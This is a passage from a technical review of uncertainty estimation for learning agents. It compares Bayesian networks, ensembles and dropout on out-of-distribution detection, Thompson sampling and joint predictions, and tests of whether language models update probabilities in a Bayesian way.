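The ensembles of Bayesian networks had a higher AUROC on unfamiliar data than plain ensembles at every size, although the margin was very small for large ensembles. The extra spread around each peak slightly helped detection of unfamiliar data but harmed predictions on familiar data. A plain ensemble is the better choice for an agent that mostly sees familiar inputs and has memory for ten or more networks. An agent that can store only one network has more to gain from a Bayesian method, particularly a last-layer one, which adds little memory.

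The same experiments allow a rough comparison of SWAG with two ordinary networks at equal training computation. For the smaller image network, ordinary training took up to 100 passes through the data and SWAG took another 100, so one SWAG network needed about as much computation as two ordinary ones. The two ordinary networks had a log-likelihood of −0.175 on CIFAR-10 and −0.885 on CIFAR-100, better than the SWAG network's −0.180 and −0.960. They also needed only two runs per prediction, while SWAG averaged 200 samples. The pair also beat SWAG on film reviews and on predicting the energy of molecules. SWAG did better only with a larger CIFAR-10 network, scoring −0.146 against the pair's −0.161. The comparison leaves out the search for SWAG's learning rate, which tried 21 values for each network. Jordahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that the small gain in detection may not justify the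 extra computation for ensembles of Bayesian networks.

### Detection after training on few examples

The most favorable evidence for Bayesian detection comes from small datasets. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained ordinary networks and mean-field Bayesian networks on up to 5,000 images. They calculated the same detection scores from both, averaging the Bayesian network's outputs over 500 samples of its weights.

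One score is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when no class stands out. Another is the largest logit, which should be low for unfamiliar images. A nearest-neighbor score compares an image's logits with those of the training images. It is low when the image is close to one class and far from the others. Mutual information is available only for the Bayesian network:

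$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\Big) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s),$$

where $p_s$ holds the probabilities from sample $s$. It measures disagreement between samples. Two samples that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same average as two that both give (0.5, 0.5), so the entropy of the average is 0.69 in both cases. Mutual information is 0.37 in the case of disagreement and zero in the case of agreement, and is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

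The table gives AUROCs averaged over four unfamiliar datasets. For networks trained on digits, these were one set of clothing images and three sets of written characters. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, they were images of house numbers, other objects, places and textures.

| Score | Network | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits | 5,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
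| Entropy | Bayesian | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Largest logit | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Largest logit | Bayesian | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbors with classes | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbors with classes | Bayesian | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mutual information | Bayesian | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The Bayesian network won every matched comparison in the table. With 500 digits, the ordinary network's entropy was worse than guessing, because it was more confident about many unfamiliar characters than about digits. (A simpler nearest-neighbor score that ignores classes had some exceptions, and on photographs the ordinary network was slightly ahead.)

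The advantage on digits overstates what Bayesian averaging contributes. The Bayesian network had a tuned prior, while the ordinary one was trained only for the best fit. The Bayesian network was also more accurate, at 92.6% against 84.2% after training on 500 digits. In the photograph test, both networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, and the advantage in entropy shrank to less than one percentage point. Raina and Schmah didn't test an ensemble or an equally carefully regularized ordinary network, so their results don't show how much of the gain requires a distribution over weights.

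The choice of score matters as much as the choice of network. With 5,000 digits, a nearest-neighbor score on the ordinary network reached 0.94, nearly matching the 0.96 from the Bayesian network's entropy, which needed 500 samples per image. In the HMC study, the specialized Mahalanobis detector beat the Bayesian average on both unfamiliar datasets.

On photographs, mutual information was far worse at detecting unfamiliar data than the entropy of the average prediction, even though it isolates epistemic uncertainty and so should suit the task. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, a separate Gaussian for each weight centered on its pretrained value. Samples from a narrow posterior around one solution often agree even when they are all wrong.

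Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested both calibration and detection on three synthetic two-class datasets with known class probabilities. Four of the six methods used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. The other two were a Gaussian process and a mixture model. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but none of the four neural-network methods consistently gave higher uncertainty far from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond these datasets, but the result agrees with the toy tests of dropout described earlier.

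They also explain why good calibration gives so little protection here. Suppose an agent has seen a tool succeed once. The raw frequency is 100%, which is an unbiased estimate over many repetitions of the experiment but far too confident after one call. A Beta(1,1) prior gives 67%. The prior biases the estimate towards one half, which is what an agent needs where data are scarce. This bias has little effect on calibration scores, because most test inputs come from regions with plenty of data.

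### Language models and the effect of size

Bayesian adapters show some benefit when test questions differ from the training questions. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on elementary science questions and tested it on other science exams and on subjects such as law and health. On these tests too, the paper's Bayesian adapter, Laplace-LoRA, was better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning. These results show better calibration under shift, but they do not establish that the adapter's uncertainty can detect a question outside the model's knowledge.

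In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), Andreas Kirsch argues that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones. If a network's prediction averages $M$ independent parts, each with variance $s^2$ between training runs, the prediction has variance $s^2/M$. With 16 parts, a standard deviation of 0.20 falls to 0.05. Several such networks will therefore disagree a quarter as much, even though none was trained on more data. Kirsch calls this the collapse of epistemic uncertainty. He found it in explicit ensembles of ensembles and in larger image classifiers, and recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large models into smaller ones.

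Greater size doesn't have to have this effect. The very wide networks described earlier converge to a Gaussian process whose posterior variance stays above zero, because their parts do not simply average out. The argument is strongest as a warning that low disagreement between large models may reflect how they were built as well as the evidence they were given. The fine-tuned text ensembles also showed low disagreement, but probably because their members had a common starting point.

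### Is detection a fair test of uncertainty?

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues reject the premise of most detection tests in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two. If a picture of an airplane has one of those features, the classifier will confidently label it a cat or a dog. The classifier may also be very uncertain about a blurred picture of a dog, even though that kind of picture is familiar. Uncertainty about the label is different from unfamiliarity of the input, so a better posterior over the classifier's weights won't necessarily make its uncertainty a better indicator of unfamiliarity. Distances between internal features have a similar problem, because training can discard whatever makes an input unusual.

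D'Angelo and Henning's argument in the previous section supports the same conclusion. The best reply is that many agents need to know whether to trust an answer, not where the input came from. For that purpose, high confidence on an unusual but correctly classified dog is a success, even though it lowers the AUROC.

A fairer test mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, counts every answer to an unanswerable input as an error, and measures accuracy among the confident predictions. The bacteria test did this, and even the best method failed badly. The reply therefore justifies the purpose of uncertainty estimates but not their current performance. If an agent must recognize inputs that none of its answers fit, it needs a separate detector or an explicit hypothesis that the input is something new.

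### The methods side by side

The table lists the calibration errors from Seligmann and colleagues first for the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, then for the animal photographs from new locations. The AUROCs are for entropy after training on 1,000 digits. Training compute is relative to one ordinary network. The studies used different networks and datasets, so small differences between rows mean little.

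| Method | Calibration error under shift | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Seligmann and colleagues: 0.217; 0.140 | Raina and Schmah: 0.73 | Ovadia and colleagues: one run per prediction |
| Temperature scaling | Ovadia and colleagues: 0.180 (upper quartile, CIFAR-10) | Ovadia and colleagues: highest uncertainty on house numbers | Ovadia and colleagues: one run, plus a fit to validation data |
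| Monte Carlo dropout | Seligmann and colleagues: 0.141; 0.138 | Ovadia and colleagues: clearer separation than a single network on text | Seligmann and colleagues: training 1×; one run per sample |
| Mean-field inference | Seligmann and colleagues: 0.268; 0.097 (last layer only) | Raina and Schmah: 0.92 | Seligmann and colleagues: training about 5×, or 1.6× to 3.7× for the last layer |
| SWAG | Seligmann and colleagues: 0.018; 0.117 | Jordahn and colleagues: slightly improves large ensembles | Seligmann and colleagues: training 1× to 1.5×; much more storage |
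| Laplace, last layer | Seligmann and colleagues: 0.203; 0.053 | Jordahn and colleagues: slightly improves large ensembles | Seligmann and colleagues: training 1× |
| Deep ensemble | Seligmann and colleagues: 0.075; 0.019 | Jordahn and colleagues: slightly behind ensembles of Bayesian networks | Ovadia and colleagues: computation and storage multiplied by the number of networks |

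## What happens when an agent acts on these uncertainty estimates?

In the tests described so far, the experimenters chose the inputs. An agent partly chooses its own, because its actions affect what it observes next and therefore what it can learn. If its uncertainty about an option is too small, it may never try the option and discover its mistake. If the uncertainty never shrinks, the agent keeps trying options it should have given up on.

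The usual scores for uncertainty estimates can miss an agent's poor decisions. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) describe an agent that gets stuck on one mediocre action. After a while, its approximate posterior may agree quite well with the exact posterior for the data it has collected, even though the agent keeps losing reward, because both posteriors are confident about that action and close to the prior for all the others.

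### Bandits and Thompson sampling

The simplest setting for studying this is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees the reward for that action only. In a contextual bandit, it first receives some information that affects which action is best. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward that the agent has missed by not always choosing the best action:

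$$\text{Regret}(n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\big),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the expected reward of the best action and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the action chosen at time $t$.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple way to choose actions. The agent draws one possible world from its posterior, takes the action that would be best in that world, and updates on the result. Its chance of taking an action therefore equals the probability, under its current beliefs, that the action is best.

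In the three-tool example from the start, A has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 calls, B in 400 of 1,000 and C in 2 of 5. With uniform priors, the agent's beliefs about their success rates are Beta(601,401), Beta(401,601) and Beta(3,4). The agent draws a rate from each distribution and calls the tool with the highest draw. It picks C about 18% of the time and B almost never. If C then fails five times in a row, the agent's belief about it becomes Beta(3,9), and the agent picks it about 0.6% of the time.

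If an approximation makes the spread for C three times too narrow, the agent will try C about once in 440 calls instead of once in five or six. If C is really the best tool, the agent will then take a long time to find out. The spread for C could also stay at its initial 0.17 however often the agent calls it, much as dropout's spread can stay the same regardless of the amount of data. The agent would then still choose C for about one call in eight, even after its average estimate for C had settled at the true rate of 40%, and would lose about 250 successes over 10,000 calls.

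Thompson sampling has limits even with an exact posterior. Riquelme and colleagues note that it never takes an action that has no chance of being the best, even if the result would reveal a lot about other actions. It also doesn't account for how much time is left to use what it learns.

### Two coins with the same forecast

An agent making this kind of choice needs more than good forecasts of single outcomes. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has an unknown bias with a uniform prior. Both have a 1/2 probability of heads on the next flip. But the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and $\int_0^1 \theta^2\,d\theta = 1/3$ for the other, because a first head makes a bias towards heads more likely.

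A joint prediction, which is a forecast for several outcomes together, determines how the agent will learn. The probability of heads after a first head is the probability of two heads divided by the probability of heads on the first flip. This is 1/2 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the unknown coin. An agent that earns a point for each head should start with the unknown coin. If it keeps that coin after a head and switches to the fair one after a tail, it can expect 5.75 heads in ten flips, compared with 5 if it only flips the fair coin. Single-flip forecasts give it no reason to prefer either coin, even if they are well calibrated.

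Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, show that joint predictions can matter even for one decision. A service has to recommend two of four films to a viewer, who is equally likely to be one of two types. The first film almost always pleases one type and almost never the other, and the second does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing the viewer. The third and fourth each please one type 73% of the time and the other 50%, for an average of about 62%. Ranking the films individually favors the third and fourth, but there is a 13.5% chance that the viewer will like neither. The first two are almost certain to include a film the viewer likes.

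Wen and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the outcomes being predicted, an agent that chooses the best action according to its joint prediction loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected reward. Here $d$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of that prediction from the exact posterior predictive. A divergence of 0.005 nats, for example, limits the loss to 0.1.

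Monte Carlo dropout can lose this information if the program draws a new dropout mask for each prediction. Suppose a network that predicts coin flips has two equally likely masks, one of which gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the program keeps the same mask for two flips, the probability of two heads is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$. If it draws a new mask for each flip, the flips become independent and the probability is 0.25, as for a fair coin. Redrawing the mask turns the epistemic uncertainty into noise, although the forecast for any single flip is still 0.5.

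*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) chooses batches of images for a person to label. It keeps the dropout masks fixed across inputs so that it can detect when two labels would give the network the same information. A common method, BALD, scores each image separately and takes the highest scores, which can fill a batch with near-copies. On a set of handwritten digits that contained each image three times with slight noise, BALD did worse than random selection. On the ordinary digits, scoring the batch jointly reduced the number of labels needed for 95% accuracy from about 250 to 200.

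### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) measures how well common methods make joint predictions. It generates two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs from random neural networks, at three noise levels and with 1 to 1,000 training examples. It then tunes each method and measures how far the method's forecasts are from the true probabilities, for one label at a time and for ten labels together.

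| Method | Calibration error | Loss, one label (nats) | Loss, ten labels together (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field (Bayes by backprop) | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
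| SGLD | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A hypermodel is a network that turns random numbers into weights for another network. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its loss for ten is roughly ten times its loss for one. The same is true of the deep ensemble, dropout and mean-field inference, so they gained almost nothing from their distributions over weights. The other three methods did gain, but they had slightly higher calibration errors than these four, so a user who chose by calibration would have picked the wrong methods.

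The researchers then used the same kind of random network to define a bandit with 1,000 actions and 50-dimensional inputs, and ran Thompson sampling with each method's posterior. They left out SGLD because it needed too much computation. Over 50,000 steps, a method's regret was highly correlated with its loss when predicting ten labels jointly, but not significantly correlated with its loss when predicting one. The joint results and the regret rankings changed little when the researchers varied the activation function and width of the networks that generated the data.

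These results differ from those for image classifiers, where ensembles were the safest choice, partly because the tasks differ. The image tests scored one prediction at a time, usually after training on plenty of data, whereas prior functions helped most here when data were scarce. The testbed also suits the methods unusually well, since they use the same kind of network that generated the data. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) again finds a strong correlation between the quality of joint predictions and the quality of decisions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) improves joint predictions with less computation by attaching a small network, called an epinet, to an ordinary one. Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, but the coin example does not depend on any experiment.

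### Passing uncertainty back through time

In reinforcement learning, an action can also change the situation the agent will face later. Many methods learn the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. If state $s_1$ leads to $s_2$ with reward $r$, the values satisfy

$$V(s_1) = r + \gamma V(s_2),$$

where $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose $r=0$ and $\gamma=1$, and the agent correctly believes that $V(s_2)$ is 10 with a standard deviation of 3. It should believe exactly the same about $V(s_1)$.

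In the 2018 paper that contains the duplicate-data lemma, Osband and colleagues prove that a common training method gets this wrong. It gives $V(s_1)$ its own Gaussian, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and minimizes the expected squared difference between the two values while treating them as independent. That difference is

$$(m-10)^2 + \sigma^2 + 3^2,$$

which is lowest at $m = 10$ and $\sigma = 0$. The agent becomes certain about $s_1$ although it knows no more than before, and so has no reason to go through $s_1$ to explore $s_2$. More accurate inference about each value separately does not help, because the error lies in the assumption of independence.

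An ensemble avoids this if each member learns from its own forecasts. Three members that value $s_2$ at 7, 10 and 13 will learn 7, 10 and 13 for $s_1$ too. But this requires the members' forecasts to differ, and resampling the data may not make them differ. If an agent has never received a reward, every resampled copy of its data contains only zero rewards, so all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere.

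Osband and colleagues add a fixed random function to each member of the ensemble. Member $k$ predicts $f_k(x) + p_k(x)$, where $p_k$ is a randomly initialized network that is never trained. Training adjusts $f_k$ so that the sum fits the data. The members then agree where there are data but can still disagree elsewhere.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, this reproduces exact inference. Take the one-weight network from the section on dropout, with $N$ targets averaging 2. Each member draws a weight $\tilde{w}$ from the standard Gaussian prior, adds noise of variance 1 to every target, and finds the $w$ that minimizes

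$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\tilde{y}_i - w)^2 + (\tilde{w} - w)^2.$$

The solution is $w = (\tilde{w} + \sum_i \tilde{y}_i)/(N+1)$. Across members, its mean is $2N/(N+1)$ and its variance is $1/(N+1)$, both matching the posterior. Unlike dropout's spread, this one shrinks as $N$ grows. Writing $w$ as $\tilde{w}$ plus a trained correction gives the version with a prior function. Neither version is exact in deep networks, where the researchers found that adding a prior function worked much better than pulling the weights towards random values.

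"Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests ensembles with prior functions on tasks that are nearly impossible to solve by trying actions at random. In one, the agent moves down an $N$ by $N$ grid, going left or right at each step. Each move right reduces the reward by $0.01/N$, except in the last column, where it earns 1. Going right every time earns 0.99, and every other plan earns zero or less. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts, which is over a billion billion at $N = 60$. For ensembles of 20 networks with prior functions, the number of attempts grew roughly with the cube of $N$, and they were the only method that worked on large grids. Ensembles without prior functions did better than random exploration but failed on large grids, and dropout did poorly.

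In another task, the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it on a cart. It received a small penalty for every movement and no reward until the pole was upright. Only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive reward. Prior functions also made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The researchers chose all three tasks because they require exploration, so the results are little evidence of how often ordinary tasks require it.

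### Exact updating on the last layer

Riquelme and colleagues made a broader comparison on contextual bandits. One of their methods, NeuralLinear, separates learning a representation from estimating uncertainty. An ordinary network turns each context into a list of features $z$. For each action $a$, the agent then keeps an exact Bayesian linear regression from these features to the reward. If the rows of $Z_a$ hold the features from every time it chose $a$, and $r_a$ holds the rewards, the coefficients have the posterior

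$$\beta_a \sim \mathcal{N}(m_a, \sigma_a^2\Sigma_a), \qquad \Sigma_a = \big(Z_a^\top Z_a + \lambda I\big)^{-1}, \qquad m_a = \Sigma_a Z_a^\top r_a,$$

for a given noise variance $\sigma_a^2$, which the agent also estimates, and a prior centered on zero with precision $\lambda/\sigma_a^2$. Each observation adds one term to $Z_a^\top Z_a$ and one to $Z_a^\top r_a$, so the update is again a matter of adding up, as with the Beta counts. The agent draws coefficients for every action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

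The wheel bandit is an artificial problem with adjustable difficulty. Contexts are random points in a disk. A safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2, and four others usually give about 1. But near the rim, one of those four, depending on the quadrant, gives 50. In the version shown below, only 10% of points are close enough to the rim for this larger reward. The table shows regret as a percentage of the regret of an agent choosing at random. The ranges cover three settings of each method, one guessed in advance and two tuned on the mushroom and shuttle problems.

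| Method | Mushrooms | Space shuttle | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLinear | 1.9–2.4 | 0.5–1.3 | 10–36 |
| Exact linear regression on raw inputs | 1.8–2.6 | 6.9–7.4 | 11–81 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 2.2–5.6 | 0.5–1.2 | 63–103 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.7–5.6 | 1.3–2.4 | 63–108 |
| Mean-field (Bayes by backprop) | 3.6–10.9 | 1.9–25.3 | 59–102 |
| Ordinary network, best guess only | 3.3–6.7 | 2.2–2.9 | 74–105 |
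| Ordinary network, some random actions | 2.4–5.0 | 1.1–2.1 | 67–85 |

An agent that always took the safe action on the wheel would score about 120, so the results above 100 come from agents that had nearly stopped exploring. NeuralLinear kept exploring and, unlike linear regression on the raw inputs, could handle the shuttle problem, which needs a nonlinear representation. Its uncertainty is exact only for the current features and does not include uncertainty about the hidden layers. When the network changes, the program has to recompute the features for all its stored data.

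Mean-field inference did badly mainly because the agent needs a usable posterior after every few observations, which leaves no time to train to convergence. In a linear model, where a formula gives the best mean-field solution, using it always beat gradient training. The loss from incomplete training was far larger than the difference between the mean-field solution and the exact posterior.

Overestimating uncertainty can hurt an agent more than underestimating it. In a simulated linear bandit, the mean-field approximation, which understates the spread of each weight, had lower regret than the exact posterior. A second approximation, which kept each weight's correct spread but dropped the correlations, had very high regret with 30 inputs. In the earlier example of two weights with a correlation of −0.9, this second approximation gives their sum a standard deviation of 1.41, about three times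 the correct value. With many inputs, an agent using it spends much of its time testing combinations of weights that the data have already ruled out.

### When an agent can decline or ask

In the mushroom problem, the agent can eat a mushroom or leave it. Eating a safe mushroom gives a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one gives 5 or −35 with equal probability, an average of −15. Leaving a mushroom gives 0. If $p$ is the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, eating it gives an average reward of $5 - 20p$, so the agent should leave it whenever $p$ exceeds 25%.

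Suppose the agent could also ask an expert, which reduces its reward by 1. Asking has an expected reward of $5(1-p) - 1$ and is the best choice when $p$ is between about 7% and 80%. If a network estimates $p$ at 3% when the true figure is 20%, the agent will eat the mushroom for an expected reward of 1, when asking would have given it 3. For a single mushroom, the agent needs only a calibrated probability, and a better joint prediction would not change its choice.

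Caution has a drawback over many mushrooms, because an agent that declines one doesn't find out whether it was safe. A linear model that always followed its best guess had 14.3% of the random agent's regret. Taking a random action 1% of the time reduced this to 3.4%. An agent that declines or asks when it is unsure therefore still needs some way to learn from the cases it avoids, and asking provides one if the agent updates on the answer.

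### Updating the forecast directly

A newer approach avoids having to define a proper posterior over weights. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making*, start from the forecast for the next outcome, which a network computes, and update it after each observation. An earlier version, *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), gives the details. The main algorithm, HiLoFi, resembles a Kalman filter. After each outcome $y_t$, it changes the weights in proportion to the forecast error:

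$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t).$$

The gain $K_t$ is larger for weights that are still uncertain and have a strong effect on the forecast. To calculate it, the program keeps a full covariance matrix for the last layer and a compressed one for the hidden layers. With $L$ and $H$ for the derivatives of the output with respect to the two groups of weights, the forecast has variance

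$$\underbrace{L\,\Sigma_{\text{last}}\,L^\top + H\,\Sigma_{\text{hidden}}\,H^\top}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{R}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Unlike NeuralLinear, the method includes some uncertainty about the hidden layers and doesn't need stored data. Its forecasts also approximately satisfy the martingale property. Under the agent's own forecast, the expected error $y_t - \hat{y}_t$ is zero, so the expected change in the weights is also zero. The property is only approximate for the forecasts because the network's output is not linear in the weights.

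For Thompson sampling, the agent draws a reward for each action from this forecast instead of drawing weights. The draw may then include the noise $R$, which never shrinks and could keep the agent exploring for no benefit. In some tests, the researchers set $R$ to zero to prevent this.

In the experiments, uncertainty mattered more when the agent got less feedback. The agent classified 60,000 handwritten digits, seeing each one once. When it learned the correct digit after every guess, all the methods did about equally well. When it learned only whether its guess was right, the three variants of the new method earned the most reward. On data from a video service whose users' behavior changed over time, HiLoFi earned the highest average daily reward and was the second fastest. A variational last-layer method did better at finding the maximum of an unknown function, but took longer.

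Overall, Duran-Martin and colleagues report inference 10 to 100 times faster than classical Thompson sampling, with comparable or better decisions. But too much compression can hide uncertainty. With only one direction of uncertainty for the hidden layers, HiLoFi showed no extra uncertainty in a gap between data points, and the extra uncertainty appeared only with more directions. The method is also sensitive to outliers, and its error bounds leave out the error from approximating the network as linear. The tests used only small networks.

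### Strong agents without explicit uncertainty

Many strong agents have never used such uncertainty estimates. Osband and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that most leading reinforcement-learning algorithms did not represent uncertainty, and that agents could reach superhuman performance on particular tasks without a prior. Most language models that now work as agents also have a single setting of their weights rather than a distribution over them. Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of ordinary training often provided enough exploration. On a forest-cover classification problem, an ordinary network that always chose the action it predicted would be best had 28% to 32% of the random agent's regret, hardly worse than NeuralLinear's 28% to 30%.

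Random exploration is enough for tasks where rewards are frequent and mistakes do little harm. A simulator can supply millions of attempts, and random actions will find most of the rewards. In the grid task with $N = 10$, random exploration needs only on the order of a thousand attempts. But with $N = 60$ no simulator is fast enough, and outside a simulator even a thousand failures may be too many. The case for explicit uncertainty is therefore strongest when useful evidence is rare or hard to collect. The agent then needs uncertainty estimates that shrink as it learns and that carry over correctly from one prediction to the next. Several popular approximations, including standard dropout, failed tests of these properties.

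## Can language models update probabilities correctly from evidence in a prompt?

A deployed language model's weights are fixed, and so is a Bayesian adapter's distribution over weights. When an agent calls a tool, the result goes into the context, the text the model takes as input for its next output. The agent can learn during a task only by processing that text, a process called in-context learning. The context contains the history that a belief state would summarize, so the model's forecasts could still change with each observation as Bayes' rule requires.

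### In-context learning as implicit inference

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that they do. A training document usually sticks to one topic, format or task, so a model that predicts its next word well has to work out from the earlier words what kind of document it is. If $c$ stands for that hidden task, the ideal prediction is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\,p(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

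This is the posterior predictive, with the hidden task in place of a tool's success rate. The inference is implicit because the network doesn't have to store $p(c \mid \text{prompt})$ as a list of numbers. The original argument was about simplified settings, in which researchers control the distribution of training tasks.

Kang (2026) builds on this idea in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proving that agents that learn their opponents' strategies by Bayesian updating, and act on a draw from the posterior, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of repeated games. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes Bayesian updating, so it applies to real language models only if they update this way.

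Falck and colleagues tested that assumption on data whose order carried no information. They checked whether the models' forecasts had the martingale property, meaning that the forecasts don't drift on average. An early version, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reports violations in three experiments. The tests included outcomes like coin flips and numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Kang lists the study among the findings that support Bayesian in-context learning, but its results are evidence against it.

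A tester who sees only sampled outputs may mistake effects of sampling for changes in the model's beliefs. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) therefore reads the model's probabilities directly and tracks how they change as the model conditions on its own outputs.

Passing the martingale test would not show that a model updates correctly either. Suppose a forecaster moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. From 0.75, a success moves the forecast to 0.775 and a failure moves it to 0.675. The average of these, weighted by the forecast, is 0.75, as the test requires. But if the forecaster starts at 0.5 and sees eight successes followed by two failures, it ends at 0.64, while the same outcomes with the failures first take it to 0.74. The Beta calculation gives 0.75 in both cases. The forecaster's estimate also never converges, because one failure after a thousand calls still lowers it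 by a tenth. Jannik Kossen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do weight evidence by its position in the prompt.

Letting the order of the data affect predictions is a mistake only if the order is uninformative, and in most text it carries information. Falck's results therefore rule out one simple kind of Bayesian model, which treats the data as exchangeable (meaning their order doesn't matter), more firmly than they rule out Bayesian updating in general.

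Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, which tested models on biased coins. The models often started with a wrong prior, but then broadly followed the Bayesian posterior as flips accumulated. Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to the priors rather than to faulty updates. Errors from a wrong prior shrink with more data. For example, if a model starts with the equivalent of a Beta(14,6) prior, which gives a 70% expectation of heads, its estimate falls to 63% after five heads in ten flips and to 53% after 50 heads in 100 flips. A bad prior will therefore still have most of its effect on an agent that gets only a few observations.

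### Betting against a model's stated probabilities

All this concerns the probabilities a model uses to predict its next output. An agent can also be asked to state its beliefs, but the numbers it gives may not form a probability distribution. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked whether they did before testing any updates.

One test is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if an event occurs, at a price set by its stated probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In a separate conversation, it gave an 88% chance that China would not. Buying both contracts would cost $1.23 and pay exactly $1.

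Filbry and colleagues looked for three kinds of inconsistency, with ten scenarios for each:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one, which the Taiwan answers did not.
- A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.
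- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. Gemini gave 3% for "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan and 10% for a death toll in "four figures".

The rate of inconsistency exceeded 50% in nearly every combination of model and test when the questions were asked in separate conversations. When the same questions were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model.

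The rates are high partly because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness. One pair of descriptions also isn't quite equivalent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so it was sensible for Qwen 2.5 to give 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down. But gaps like the 23 points on Taiwan are too large to explain in these ways.

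The low rates are also easy to overrate, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100% to give a consistent probability for the opposite outcome, whether or not 35% was a reasonable estimate. An agent's consistency therefore depends on being able to see the earlier numbers. Two sessions of the same agent, or two agents running on the same model, may hold contradictory beliefs.

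### Twenty questions and an invented protein world

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two settings. In the first, the model played twenty questions to identify an animal. After each answer, it proposed possible animals and rated how well each fit all the answers so far. The researchers turned these ratings into a probability distribution. For comparison, they separately asked the model how probable each answer would be for each animal, and combined those likelihoods using Bayes' rule.

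Suppose the answers are that the animal swims and that people keep it as a pet. The model gives these answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for an otter, and 0.70 and 0.99 for a dog. Bayes' rule then puts the otter at 6% and the dog at 94%. If the model rates the overall fit at 0.3 for the otter and 0.9 for the dog, its stated belief is 25% and 75%, which contradicts its own likelihoods. The comparison measures only internal consistency, so a model with false beliefs about animals, such as that whales are fish, could pass it and still lose the game.

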